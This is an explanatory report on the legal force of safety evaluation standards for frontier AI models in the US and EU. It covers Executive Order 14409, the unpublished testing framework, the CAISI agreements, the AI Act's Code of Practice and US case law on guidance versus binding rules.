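# Legal enforceability of safety evaluation standards for frontier AI models

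## Evaluation standards and the legal forms they can take

A safety evaluation of a frontier AI model is a structured test of whether the model could help cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards would prevent that harm. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them, their capabilities or their developer's revenue. An evaluator might give the model a series of hacking problems, or ask it for help with a dangerous pathogen, and score the answers. Developers test their own models, and governments run some tests too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs evaluations within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased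 models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

An evaluation standard specifies how to run a safety test and how to interpret the result. Carmakers have long worked under such standards. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé, compares AI testing with car testing, in which US road-safety officials crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards. Frontier models have no federal counterpart. Companies, agencies and standards bodies have written most of the standards in use, often outside the procedures governments use to make binding rules. It is therefore unclear whether these standards bind the company that built the model, the agency that tests it, or a judge.

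### Method, pass mark and trigger

A safety evaluation standard can specify the test method, the threshold score and when the test must be repeated. For example, a hypothetical standard for hacking ability might require the evaluator to give the model 100 tasks. A model that solved more than 40 would be considered too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and the developer would have to run the test again after any "significant" change to the model.

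A model's score on a list of 100 tasks also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task, how long it may work, which software tools it has and whether its safeguards are on. The same model might solve 37 tasks with one attempt at each and 55 with ten. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which reveal what a model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get out of it. A law that set the limit at 40 but let the developer choose these conditions would give the developer considerable control over the result.

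The standard must also say how the pass mark accounts for sampling error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the hacking problems that matter, a score of 37 has a standard error of √(0.37 × 0.63 / 100), or about 4.8 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be between 28 and 46 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval. The model passes if the limit of 40 applies to the raw score, but fails if the developer must show that the whole interval lies below 40. Under that stricter rule, any model that solved more than 30 tasks would fail.

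Lawmakers also use thresholds to decide which models a law covers at all, and for this they have relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that developers can estimate compute before training begins and that others can verify it. It also points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods become more efficient.

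The trigger is the vaguest part of the invented standard, since a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether almost any update meets it. Real triggers range from loose to exact. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that a federal testing framework announced in June 2026 was meant for models that show a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for "incremental version numbers", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A developer can check those figures against its own records, but someone has to judge what counts as a meaningful step-change.

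### Four senses of "binding"

A standard binds the developer when ignoring it is itself illegal and carries a penalty. If a statute contains the 40-task limit, a company that releases a model with a score of 52 and no extra safeguards has broken the law, even if no one is harmed.

A standard binds the regulator when the agency must apply it as written until it properly changes it. Officials could not then reject a model that solved 37 tasks merely because they had privately come to prefer a limit of 35.

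A standard binds a court when the judge must treat it as law rather than as one party's opinion about the law. If a valid statute sets a number, such as 40, a judge must apply it even if they think it was badly chosen.

A standard can also be evidence in a liability suit, even if nobody had a duty to follow it. Suppose a developer skips a test that a standard recommends, and criminals then use its model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues for negligence, its lawyers will cite the skipped test. US courts generally let a jury consider industry standards and official recommendations when it decides whether a company took reasonable care, but the jury may find that a careful company would have done more, or that less was enough. Breaching a safety statute carries more weight, because in many states the breach can establish lack of care by itself. Compliance helps the developer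 but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

A document can be binding in one of these senses but not another. If an agency publishes the 100-task test as guidance and announces that it will not ordinarily act against a model that solves 40 tasks or fewer, a developer breaks no law by ignoring the guidance. But the agency may find it hard to punish a developer that relied on the guidance. A court will interpret the underlying statute for itself, and the hospital can still present the guidance to a jury.

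California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, could also give legal effect to federal guidance that is not binding under federal law. The statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they may meet this duty by following a federal guidance document with substantially similar or stricter reporting requirements, once the state's Office of Emergency Services has adopted regulations designating the document.

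President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to create a classified test of cyber capability and a framework for early government access to models. Developers do not have to take part, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

### Legal forms in the United States

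A statute is a law that a legislature enacts, and only another statute can change it. If Congress wrote the 40-task limit into a statute, it would have to vote again to make it 35. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, statutes are slow and politically difficult to enact, but they have more democratic legitimacy than agency rules and are open to fewer legal challenges. Agencies have more technical expertise and can revise their rules more often. Legislatures can combine statutes and agency rules. For example, the final text of SB 1047 fixed a training-cost floor of $100 million in the statute and let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027.

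Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general federal law on agency procedure, governs how federal agencies make rules. A legislative rule is an agency rule with the force of law, and an agency can issue one only if Congress has given it the power. The agency must normally use notice and comment, which means publishing its proposal, letting the public comment, issuing the final text with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and waiting at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A developer that thinks ten attempts per task is unrealistic can object before the rule binds anyone, and courts expect the agency to answer substantive objections. A valid legislative rule binds developers, the agency and the courts.

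Section 553 exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment. Lawyers call both of them guidance.

- In an interpretive rule, an agency explains how it reads words that are already law. If a statute required a new test after any "significant" change, the agency might announce that it reads the word to cover any update that adds five solved tasks.
- In a policy statement, an agency explains how it means to use its discretion, for example that it will usually open an investigation when a model solves more than 40 tasks.

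Neither form is supposed to create a new duty. An interpretive rule also does not bind courts, and it has carried less weight since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference. Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A document's label does not settle which kind of rule it is, and courts have developed tests to tell the kinds apart. Section 553 also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which could matter where the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold.

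Executive orders and voluntary agreements fall outside these classes. An executive order is the President's instruction to federal officials. A voluntary agreement can bind only the parties that sign it, and only if its terms create enforceable duties. The agreements that gave NIST's testing centre access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI began as memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such memoranda often record little more than intentions.

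Agencies also publish voluntary recommendations. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. One of them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), is to conduct a structured risk assessment before any training run or evaluation starts. The document doesn't require developers to do this, but a plaintiff could cite the practice as a sign of what careful developers do.

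State agencies work under their own states' procedure acts, so a California regulation follows Californian rules on public comment and not section 553.

### Legal forms in the European Union

A regulation is the EU's closest equivalent to a federal statute. It binds in full and applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. The AI Act of 2024, which is a regulation, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. It leaves the protocols to other documents and contains nothing like the 100 tasks or the limit of 40.

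The European Commission can fill in or adjust such a law through two kinds of binding act. A delegated act supplements or amends non-essential parts of the law within limits set by the legislature, and the Parliament or the Council can object to it. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations this way. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for carrying out the law, and is usually supervised by a committee of member states.

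A harmonised standard has a more indirect force. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. If the 100-task test became a harmonised standard, a developer could use a different test, but it would then have to prove that it had met the law.

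Codes of practice and guidelines are soft law, meaning they are not binding but still influence how people apply binding law. Under the AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, though a code does not give them the presumption of conformity. The Commission uses guidelines to explain how it interprets the Act, for instance what kind of change makes a modified model a new one. The Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over whether that interpretation is correct.

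### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Issuer | Legal form | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US President | Executive order | 2 June 2026 |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with other agencies | Voluntary framework | Finalised August 2026 |
| CAISI testing agreements | NIST and five developers | Voluntary agreements | August 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI; later renegotiated); May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI) |
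| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House and six companies | Voluntary accord | September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Regulation | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission, from independent experts' drafts | Code of practice | Published July 2025 |
| Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission | Guidelines | Published July 2025 |
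| SB 53 | California | Statute | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 813 | California legislature | Bill | None unless enacted |
| RAISE Act | New York | Statute | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Statute | Annual audits from 2028 |

None of the US federal entries is a statute or a legislative rule. Tam, writing for Baker McKenzie in late 2026, reported that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or evaluations before release, but that none had become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relayed a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

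In the United States, the duties that directly bind developers come from the states. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the penalties under SB 53 at up to $1 million per violation.

Work under the voluntary instruments is continuing, however. In December the Accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CAISI, now called CAISSI, has a role in the framework for testing models before deployment, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October.

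The White House met its August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. The executive order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, so the disagreement is about how the framework works in practice, which outsiders cannot check without the text.

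### Five views and four questions

There are five competing views on the legal force of these standards. The first and most literal is that voluntary frameworks and guidance bind no one. The second, opposing view is that a standard that decides outcomes in practice is a rule, whatever its label, and needs rulemaking. The third is that a regulator must follow the standards it has published. The fourth is that technical standards, whoever wrote them, gain legal force from the laws that refer to them. The fifth is a normative view that the law should hold developers to the standards they publish for themselves.

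These views differ on four questions. Will a court hear a challenge to an informal or even secret standard? If so, how closely will it examine technical choices such as the 100 tasks and the limit of 40? Will the original developer, a firm that later modifies the model, or the regulator decide whether a change is significant enough to require a new evaluation? And can formal rulemaking, which often takes more than a year, keep pace with models that developers replace within months?

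## The view that voluntary frameworks and guidance bind no one

A developer doesn't break the law by ignoring a voluntary framework, and an agency usually doesn't by abandoning one. The White House, CAISI and the European Commission all describe some of their main instruments as voluntary or non-binding, and they treat this as an advantage. Officials can change an informal standard as fast as developers change their models, companies have more reason to cooperate, and both sides can withdraw.

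Speed would matter if the newest models could find answers online to half the tasks in the hypothetical 100-task hacking test. Officials could replace those tasks within days if the test were informal, but if the tasks were part of a legislative rule, the agency would normally have to go through notice and comment to change them. Congress would probably be slower still. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) notes that AI legislation can become outdated before it leaves committee.

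The argument from cooperation rests on the fact that developers hold the models and no federal statute obliges them to give CAISI early access. A company that expects to be fined for a bad score has a reason to hand over as little as it can. Under a voluntary agreement, it risks less by letting government researchers look for weaknesses. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said in May 2026 that these collaborations "help us scale our work in the public interest", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

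President Trump himself argues mostly for freedom from regulation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he called off an earlier signing of the executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he later signed, Executive Order 14409, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

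Section 3 gives instructions to officials but not to developers. The Treasury Secretary, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to carry them out, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

Under section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, officials must develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, though the wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the Director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or both. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold.

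Section 3(b) describes what developers "would be able to" do under the framework:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

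The access period covers up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public gets the model. News reports often describe it simply as the 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public in April, government access could begin as early as 30 January. The order contains no instruction for the developer to wait for a result.

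Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so an official could not cite section 3 as authority to block a release. The clause does not ban licensing, however. Congress could still enact a licence, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Federal agencies have binding powers outside the framework, including the export controls used for an order of June 2026.

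Under section 5(c), the order gives no one an enforceable right. A developer that thought the NSA had misclassified its model could not sue under section 3, and neither could a hospital that wanted to become a trusted partner. Officials have to carry out the order, but they answer to the President for it. Clauses like this are routine in executive orders, and they do not settle whether someone could sue under a different law.

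### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Staff presented it at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the text and would give details only to companies in the process (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order does not require publication.

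Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the government then released 132 pages of records, but describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld 30 further records, totalling 60 pages. These included the framework itself, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary by the small news site Bot Mutiny of the government's letter and its index of withheld documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents. The text was still secret three months after officials finished it, and Bot Mutiny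 found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

According to the index, the framework is seven pages long, is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and is dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it on grounds that included national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. When asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework, the government identified a draft executive order from May and withheld that too.

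Defenders of the literal view can cite this last detail. If the framework rests only on an executive order that disclaims any licensing power, it has no statutory force to bind a developer. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) treats the same lack of legislation as the problem. The group says the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without any law that lets it do so.

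The other withheld records give that charge some support. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of them are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, so the government was telling developers which partners it had cleared five weeks before the framework was complete. The index does not show whether a developer could have given the model to a partner the government had not cleared. The answer would be better evidence than the framework's title of whether the framework is voluntary.

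### The CAISI agreements and the White House Accord

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow the government to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI did not need a proposed rule or a comment period to do so, and supporters of informal standards want that flexibility.

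The same flexibility lets the government do less. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Members of Congress have asked why the reports stopped, but because the testing programme is voluntary, the public has no obvious way to make the centre resume them.

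Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes. A developer monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and enforces any repairs. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

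The AI Responsibility Accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, counts 308 words and notes that the document uses "should" throughout. It also quotes the Accord's statement that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. The statement and the report both fit the view that the Accord binds no one, since officials would have little reason to turn it into law if it already bound the companies.

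After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the Accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By the same deadline, they are to form an internal team and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) instead describes the auditor date as a deadline that the White House's Super Intelligence Force set for developers. The two accounts suggest different amounts of pressure, but the legal position is the same under both. A signatory with no auditor on 1 January will have broken a public promise, and the Accord provides no penalty for that.

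The Accord also doesn't say what the auditor must test or what result is good enough. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* found in October that independent reviews had no agreed standards, and that developers and evaluators were still negotiating what the evaluators could publish. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. A court could enforce such a contract, so the auditor's duty of confidentiality might be the firmest legal duty in a voluntary audit.

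### The basis in US administrative law

Agencies can issue policy statements and interpretive rules without notice and comment. Two decisions explain what an agency gains and gives up by using this exemption.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. FPC* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a Federal Power Commission order issued during a natural gas shortage. Without notice and comment, the Commission had announced that pipeline companies should ration gas according to how customers used it rather than by their contracts. Customers who stood to lose deliveries argued that the order was a rule and required notice and comment. The court held that it was a statement of policy. The Commission still had to consider each pipeline's rationing plan in a separate proceeding, where customers could contest the policy.

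The court reasoned that a policy statement does not create a "binding norm". An agency uses it to tell people what it hopes to do. When the agency later applies the policy to someone, it must defend it "just as if the policy statement had never been issued". This is the strongest authority for the view that guidance binds no one, and it limits the agency as well as protecting the developer. Suppose a regulator with power to restrict dangerous models announced that it would usually act against any model that solved more than 40 of the 100 tasks. It could make that announcement without notice and comment. But if it then acted against a model that solved 52, it could not justify the action by citing the threshold. It would have to prove that this model was dangerous under the statute, and the developer could argue that the tasks were unrealistic.

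In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency can amend or repeal an interpretive rule without notice and comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require that procedure to issue one. The Labor Department had said in 2006 that its regulations did not entitle mortgage-loan officers to overtime pay, then decided in 2010 that they did, both times without notice and comment. The Court rejected a doctrine of the appeals court in Washington that required notice and comment when an agency substantially changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Court also said that interpretive rules lack the force of law.

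This legally supports the argument from speed. An agency that had interpreted "significant change" to mean five more solved tasks could announce next month that it now meant three. The Court did leave some protection for people who had relied on the old interpretation, because an agency may need to justify a change more fully when that reliance is serious.

Neither decision fits the federal framework neatly. The gas customers could read the Commission's order and contest the policy in a later proceeding, but the public cannot read the framework, and Executive Order 14409 creates no proceeding for contesting it. The Commission and the Labor Department were also explaining how they would use powers that Congress had given them, whereas section 3 cites no statute that governs the release of AI models. The better defence of the framework is that it is an invitation developers can decline and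 that the government has not used it to regulate anyone. Whether that is accurate depends on how officials behave when a developer declines.

### The EU Code and guidelines

The European Commission's version of the view is more limited, because its voluntary documents supplement a binding law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. Article 56 provides for codes of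 practice that show how to meet these requirements.

Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that independent experts drafted the Code with more than 1,400 stakeholders from industry, academia, civil society and rights-holders. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Article 56 then required the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to assess whether the Code was adequate. The law firm Skadden dates the Code's formal approval to 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, though a provider could still choose not to sign.

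The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework, test its model for systemic risks before and after release, and allow external evaluators. Gil Gasiola calls the provision on external evaluators controversial. The risks include cyber offences, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The signatory then compares the results with acceptance criteria it sets itself. If the 100-task test were part of its framework, the signatory could choose the limit of 40, but it would have to reduce any risk that failed its own criteria.

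Signing brings several advantages besides a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust", as Skadden notes, and treats adherence as a relevant factor when setting fines. The AI Office also undertook not to penalise signatories in the first year for failing to carry out their commitments fully, provided they were acting in good faith. The Act lets providers use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that a provider following the Code has broken the law. Some summaries overstate the benefit. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note, says that providers that sign and comply with the Code "will be deemed to comply" with the Act.

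A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act. If it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard, it must show that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. For example, it might use a different set of hacking tasks and explain why they test the same danger at least as well. It can also expect more requests for information and access, according to Skadden's summary of the guidelines.

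Meta refused to sign the Code. According to RPC, the company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went beyond the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the Code overreach. The second objection is a serious challenge to the Commission's position. If the Code goes beyond the Act, the advantages of signing put pressure on companies to accept duties that the legislature never enacted. The Commission's best answer is that companies are free to refuse, as Meta did.

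The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act, including a compute-based test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission says that the guidelines are not binding but that it will base its enforcement on them. These statements are consistent because a developer can ask the EU courts to reject the Commission's reading. Until a court does so, however, a cautious developer will probably treat the guidelines as binding.

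That choice has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

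### The cost of refusing

Critics of the literal view accept that a developer can legally refuse, but argue that the lost contracts, delayed releases or trouble with regulators may be serious enough that no sensible company would. Ropes & Gray makes a moderate version of this argument about the US framework, saying that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become de facto standards of care and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

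Government purchasing has helped make voluntary guidance binding before. Liu traces this process in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which began in 2014 as voluntary guidance for private companies. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the criteria for agencies' annual security audits around it. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memorandum gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and agencies that did badly risked losing funding for their computer systems. The framework then spread to contractors through procurement. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, later gave organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes were aligned with such standards. Liu thinks the federal government could repeat the process with frontier models because it also buys a great deal of AI.

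The history also supports those who hold this view. The Cybersecurity Framework became mandatory where the government controlled a budget or a contract, but Liu notes that it is still voluntary for private critical infrastructure as a whole. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012, had no such budget or contract power behind it. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make the code enforceable, but no member of Congress sponsored it. Soft law becomes binding only when officials use some other power, which has its own legal limits. A company that loses a federal contract because it refused testing can still sell its model to everyone else.

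Market access is a stronger objection to this view. If officials help decide which banks and utilities get a powerful model first, a developer outside the process may lose those customers to a rival inside it. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, since they could not read what they were joining. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Protect Democracy called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its lawsuit, as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Hashim and colleagues, who support stronger regulation, wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach.

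A developer may also fear enforcement under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies in 2026. A company under investigation by one part of the administration may hesitate to refuse a request from another, even without a threat. The European Commission is more open about the link between cooperation and scrutiny, and has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

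Defenders reply that all of this is pressure, which the law distinguishes from duty for good reasons. No one can fine a developer for declining the US framework or the EU Code. To punish a company, a regulator must still find a statute, prove a breach and answer the company's objections, as it had to before the voluntary document existed. Companies also cooperate for their own reasons. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

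This reply works well for the EU Code, because the Code, the Act and the consequences of not signing are all public, and a provider that refuses to sign can challenge a fine in court. It works less well for the US framework, where a developer could lose early customers without any formal decision and so might never have a penalty to challenge. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developers have refused or what happened to any that did.

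## The view that a standard which decides outcomes is a rule and needs rulemaking

Suppose officials refuse to approve any model that solves more than 40 of the 100 hacking tasks, whatever other evidence its developer offers. On this view, the limit is a legislative rule even if the agency published it as guidance, and it is invalid if the agency skipped notice and comment. The developer can't release the model whether the limit is called a rule or guidance, so it should have had the chance to object before officials set the limit.

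Judge Randolph's opinion in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) describes the problem in a well-known passage. Congress passes a broad statute, and the agency writes broad regulations under it. Over the years the agency explains those regulations in memos and circulars, and often expands them. "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation," Randolph wrote. This is faster for the agency, which may also hope to keep its decisions out of court.

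The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes close to this view when it calls the US testing arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Its main evidence is the export controls that the White House imposed when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the restriction too complex to enforce, so it shut the models down and then negotiated privately with the White House to have the controls lifted. Cato argues that outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough, and that the process is so informal that its decisions are "essentially undisputable".

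Cato also infers that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. The episode is weak evidence for that, because by Cato's account Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that the model was safe. The episode better supports the complaint that the government's standard was unpredictable.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, made a narrower demand when it wrote to the White House asking for the framework's release. CBS News quoted the group's Tim Harper as saying that the public has a right to know "the government's interpretation of the law". Publishing the framework would meet that demand, but it would not fix the lack of a public comment period.

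Cato wants Congress to pass a statute. It does not claim that the framework is a legislative rule adopted without notice and comment, and CBS News reports no such claim from the Center. The request for a statute may be more important, because a comment period cannot give an agency a power that Congress never granted. The legal argument that a standard which decides outcomes needs rulemaking comes from older disputes, in which agencies had statutory power but used it through informal technical standards.

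### Four technical standards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxins, which are by-products of moulds that grow on corn. Producers who sold corn above that level faced enforcement. The FDA had not used notice and comment, and a coalition of organisations and private citizens sued. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked whether the action level immediately imposed rights or obligations and whether it left officials genuinely free to decide otherwise.

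The judges gave more weight to the FDA's earlier wording than to its lawyers' description of the action level as a policy statement. The FDA's regulations said an action level could "define" when food was adulterated and "prohibit" a contaminant. The FDA also expected producers to obtain exemptions before selling corn above the level, which would have been unnecessary if the level bound no one. It had also announced in the Federal Register that such corn "may not be shipped in interstate commerce".

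The FDA's best argument was that showing corn exceeded 20 parts per billion would not be enough to win an enforcement case, because it would still have to prove that the corn was adulterated under the statute. The court accepted this but found that the FDA had bound itself, since its lawyer conceded that it would be very hard to prosecute a producer whose corn was below the level. The court therefore held the action level invalid. By the same reasoning, a regulator that in effect guarantees release to any model solving 40 tasks or fewer may need notice and comment for that guarantee, and the legal challenge could come from people who think the limit is too lax.

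Judge Starr dissented, though he admitted that common sense supported the majority. He would have asked only whether the agency had to defend its number with evidence in a later case, the test from the 1974 gas-rationing decision. The FDA did, so he would have upheld the action level. His test is easier to apply, but it would let an agency decide nearly every case by an informal number as long as few companies could afford to contest it.

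A year later the same court considered a standard closer to an AI benchmark. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists types of waste as hazardous, and a company can petition to have its own waste taken off the list. McLouth Steel did so in 1981 for sludge from its plant in Trenton, Michigan. EPA entered the amount of waste and the concentrations of its toxic components into a computer model, which estimated how much groundwater would dilute them before they reached a well, and then compared the results with health limits. The model used "reasonable worst case assumptions" rather than the conditions at the actual disposal site. It predicted significant contamination with lead and cadmium, and EPA rejected the petition in 1986.

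In *McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas* (1988), EPA told the court that the computer model was just one of many tools. Judge Williams gave that claim little weight and looked at what EPA had written and done before the lawsuit. EPA had announced that it "will" use the model, and that it might consider other factors if a company made a "compelling case" for them. Williams thought such an exception did little to turn a rule into a policy. He gave most weight to EPA's later decisions, which confirmed that it treated the model as binding. The court sent the case back to EPA.

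A developer could raise McLouth's objection to the 100-task test. If the regulator tests models with their safeguards switched off, it also assumes the worst case, and the developer may want to argue that nobody will be able to use its model that way. Under Williams's reasoning, a regulator that refuses to hear the argument is treating its test as a rule.

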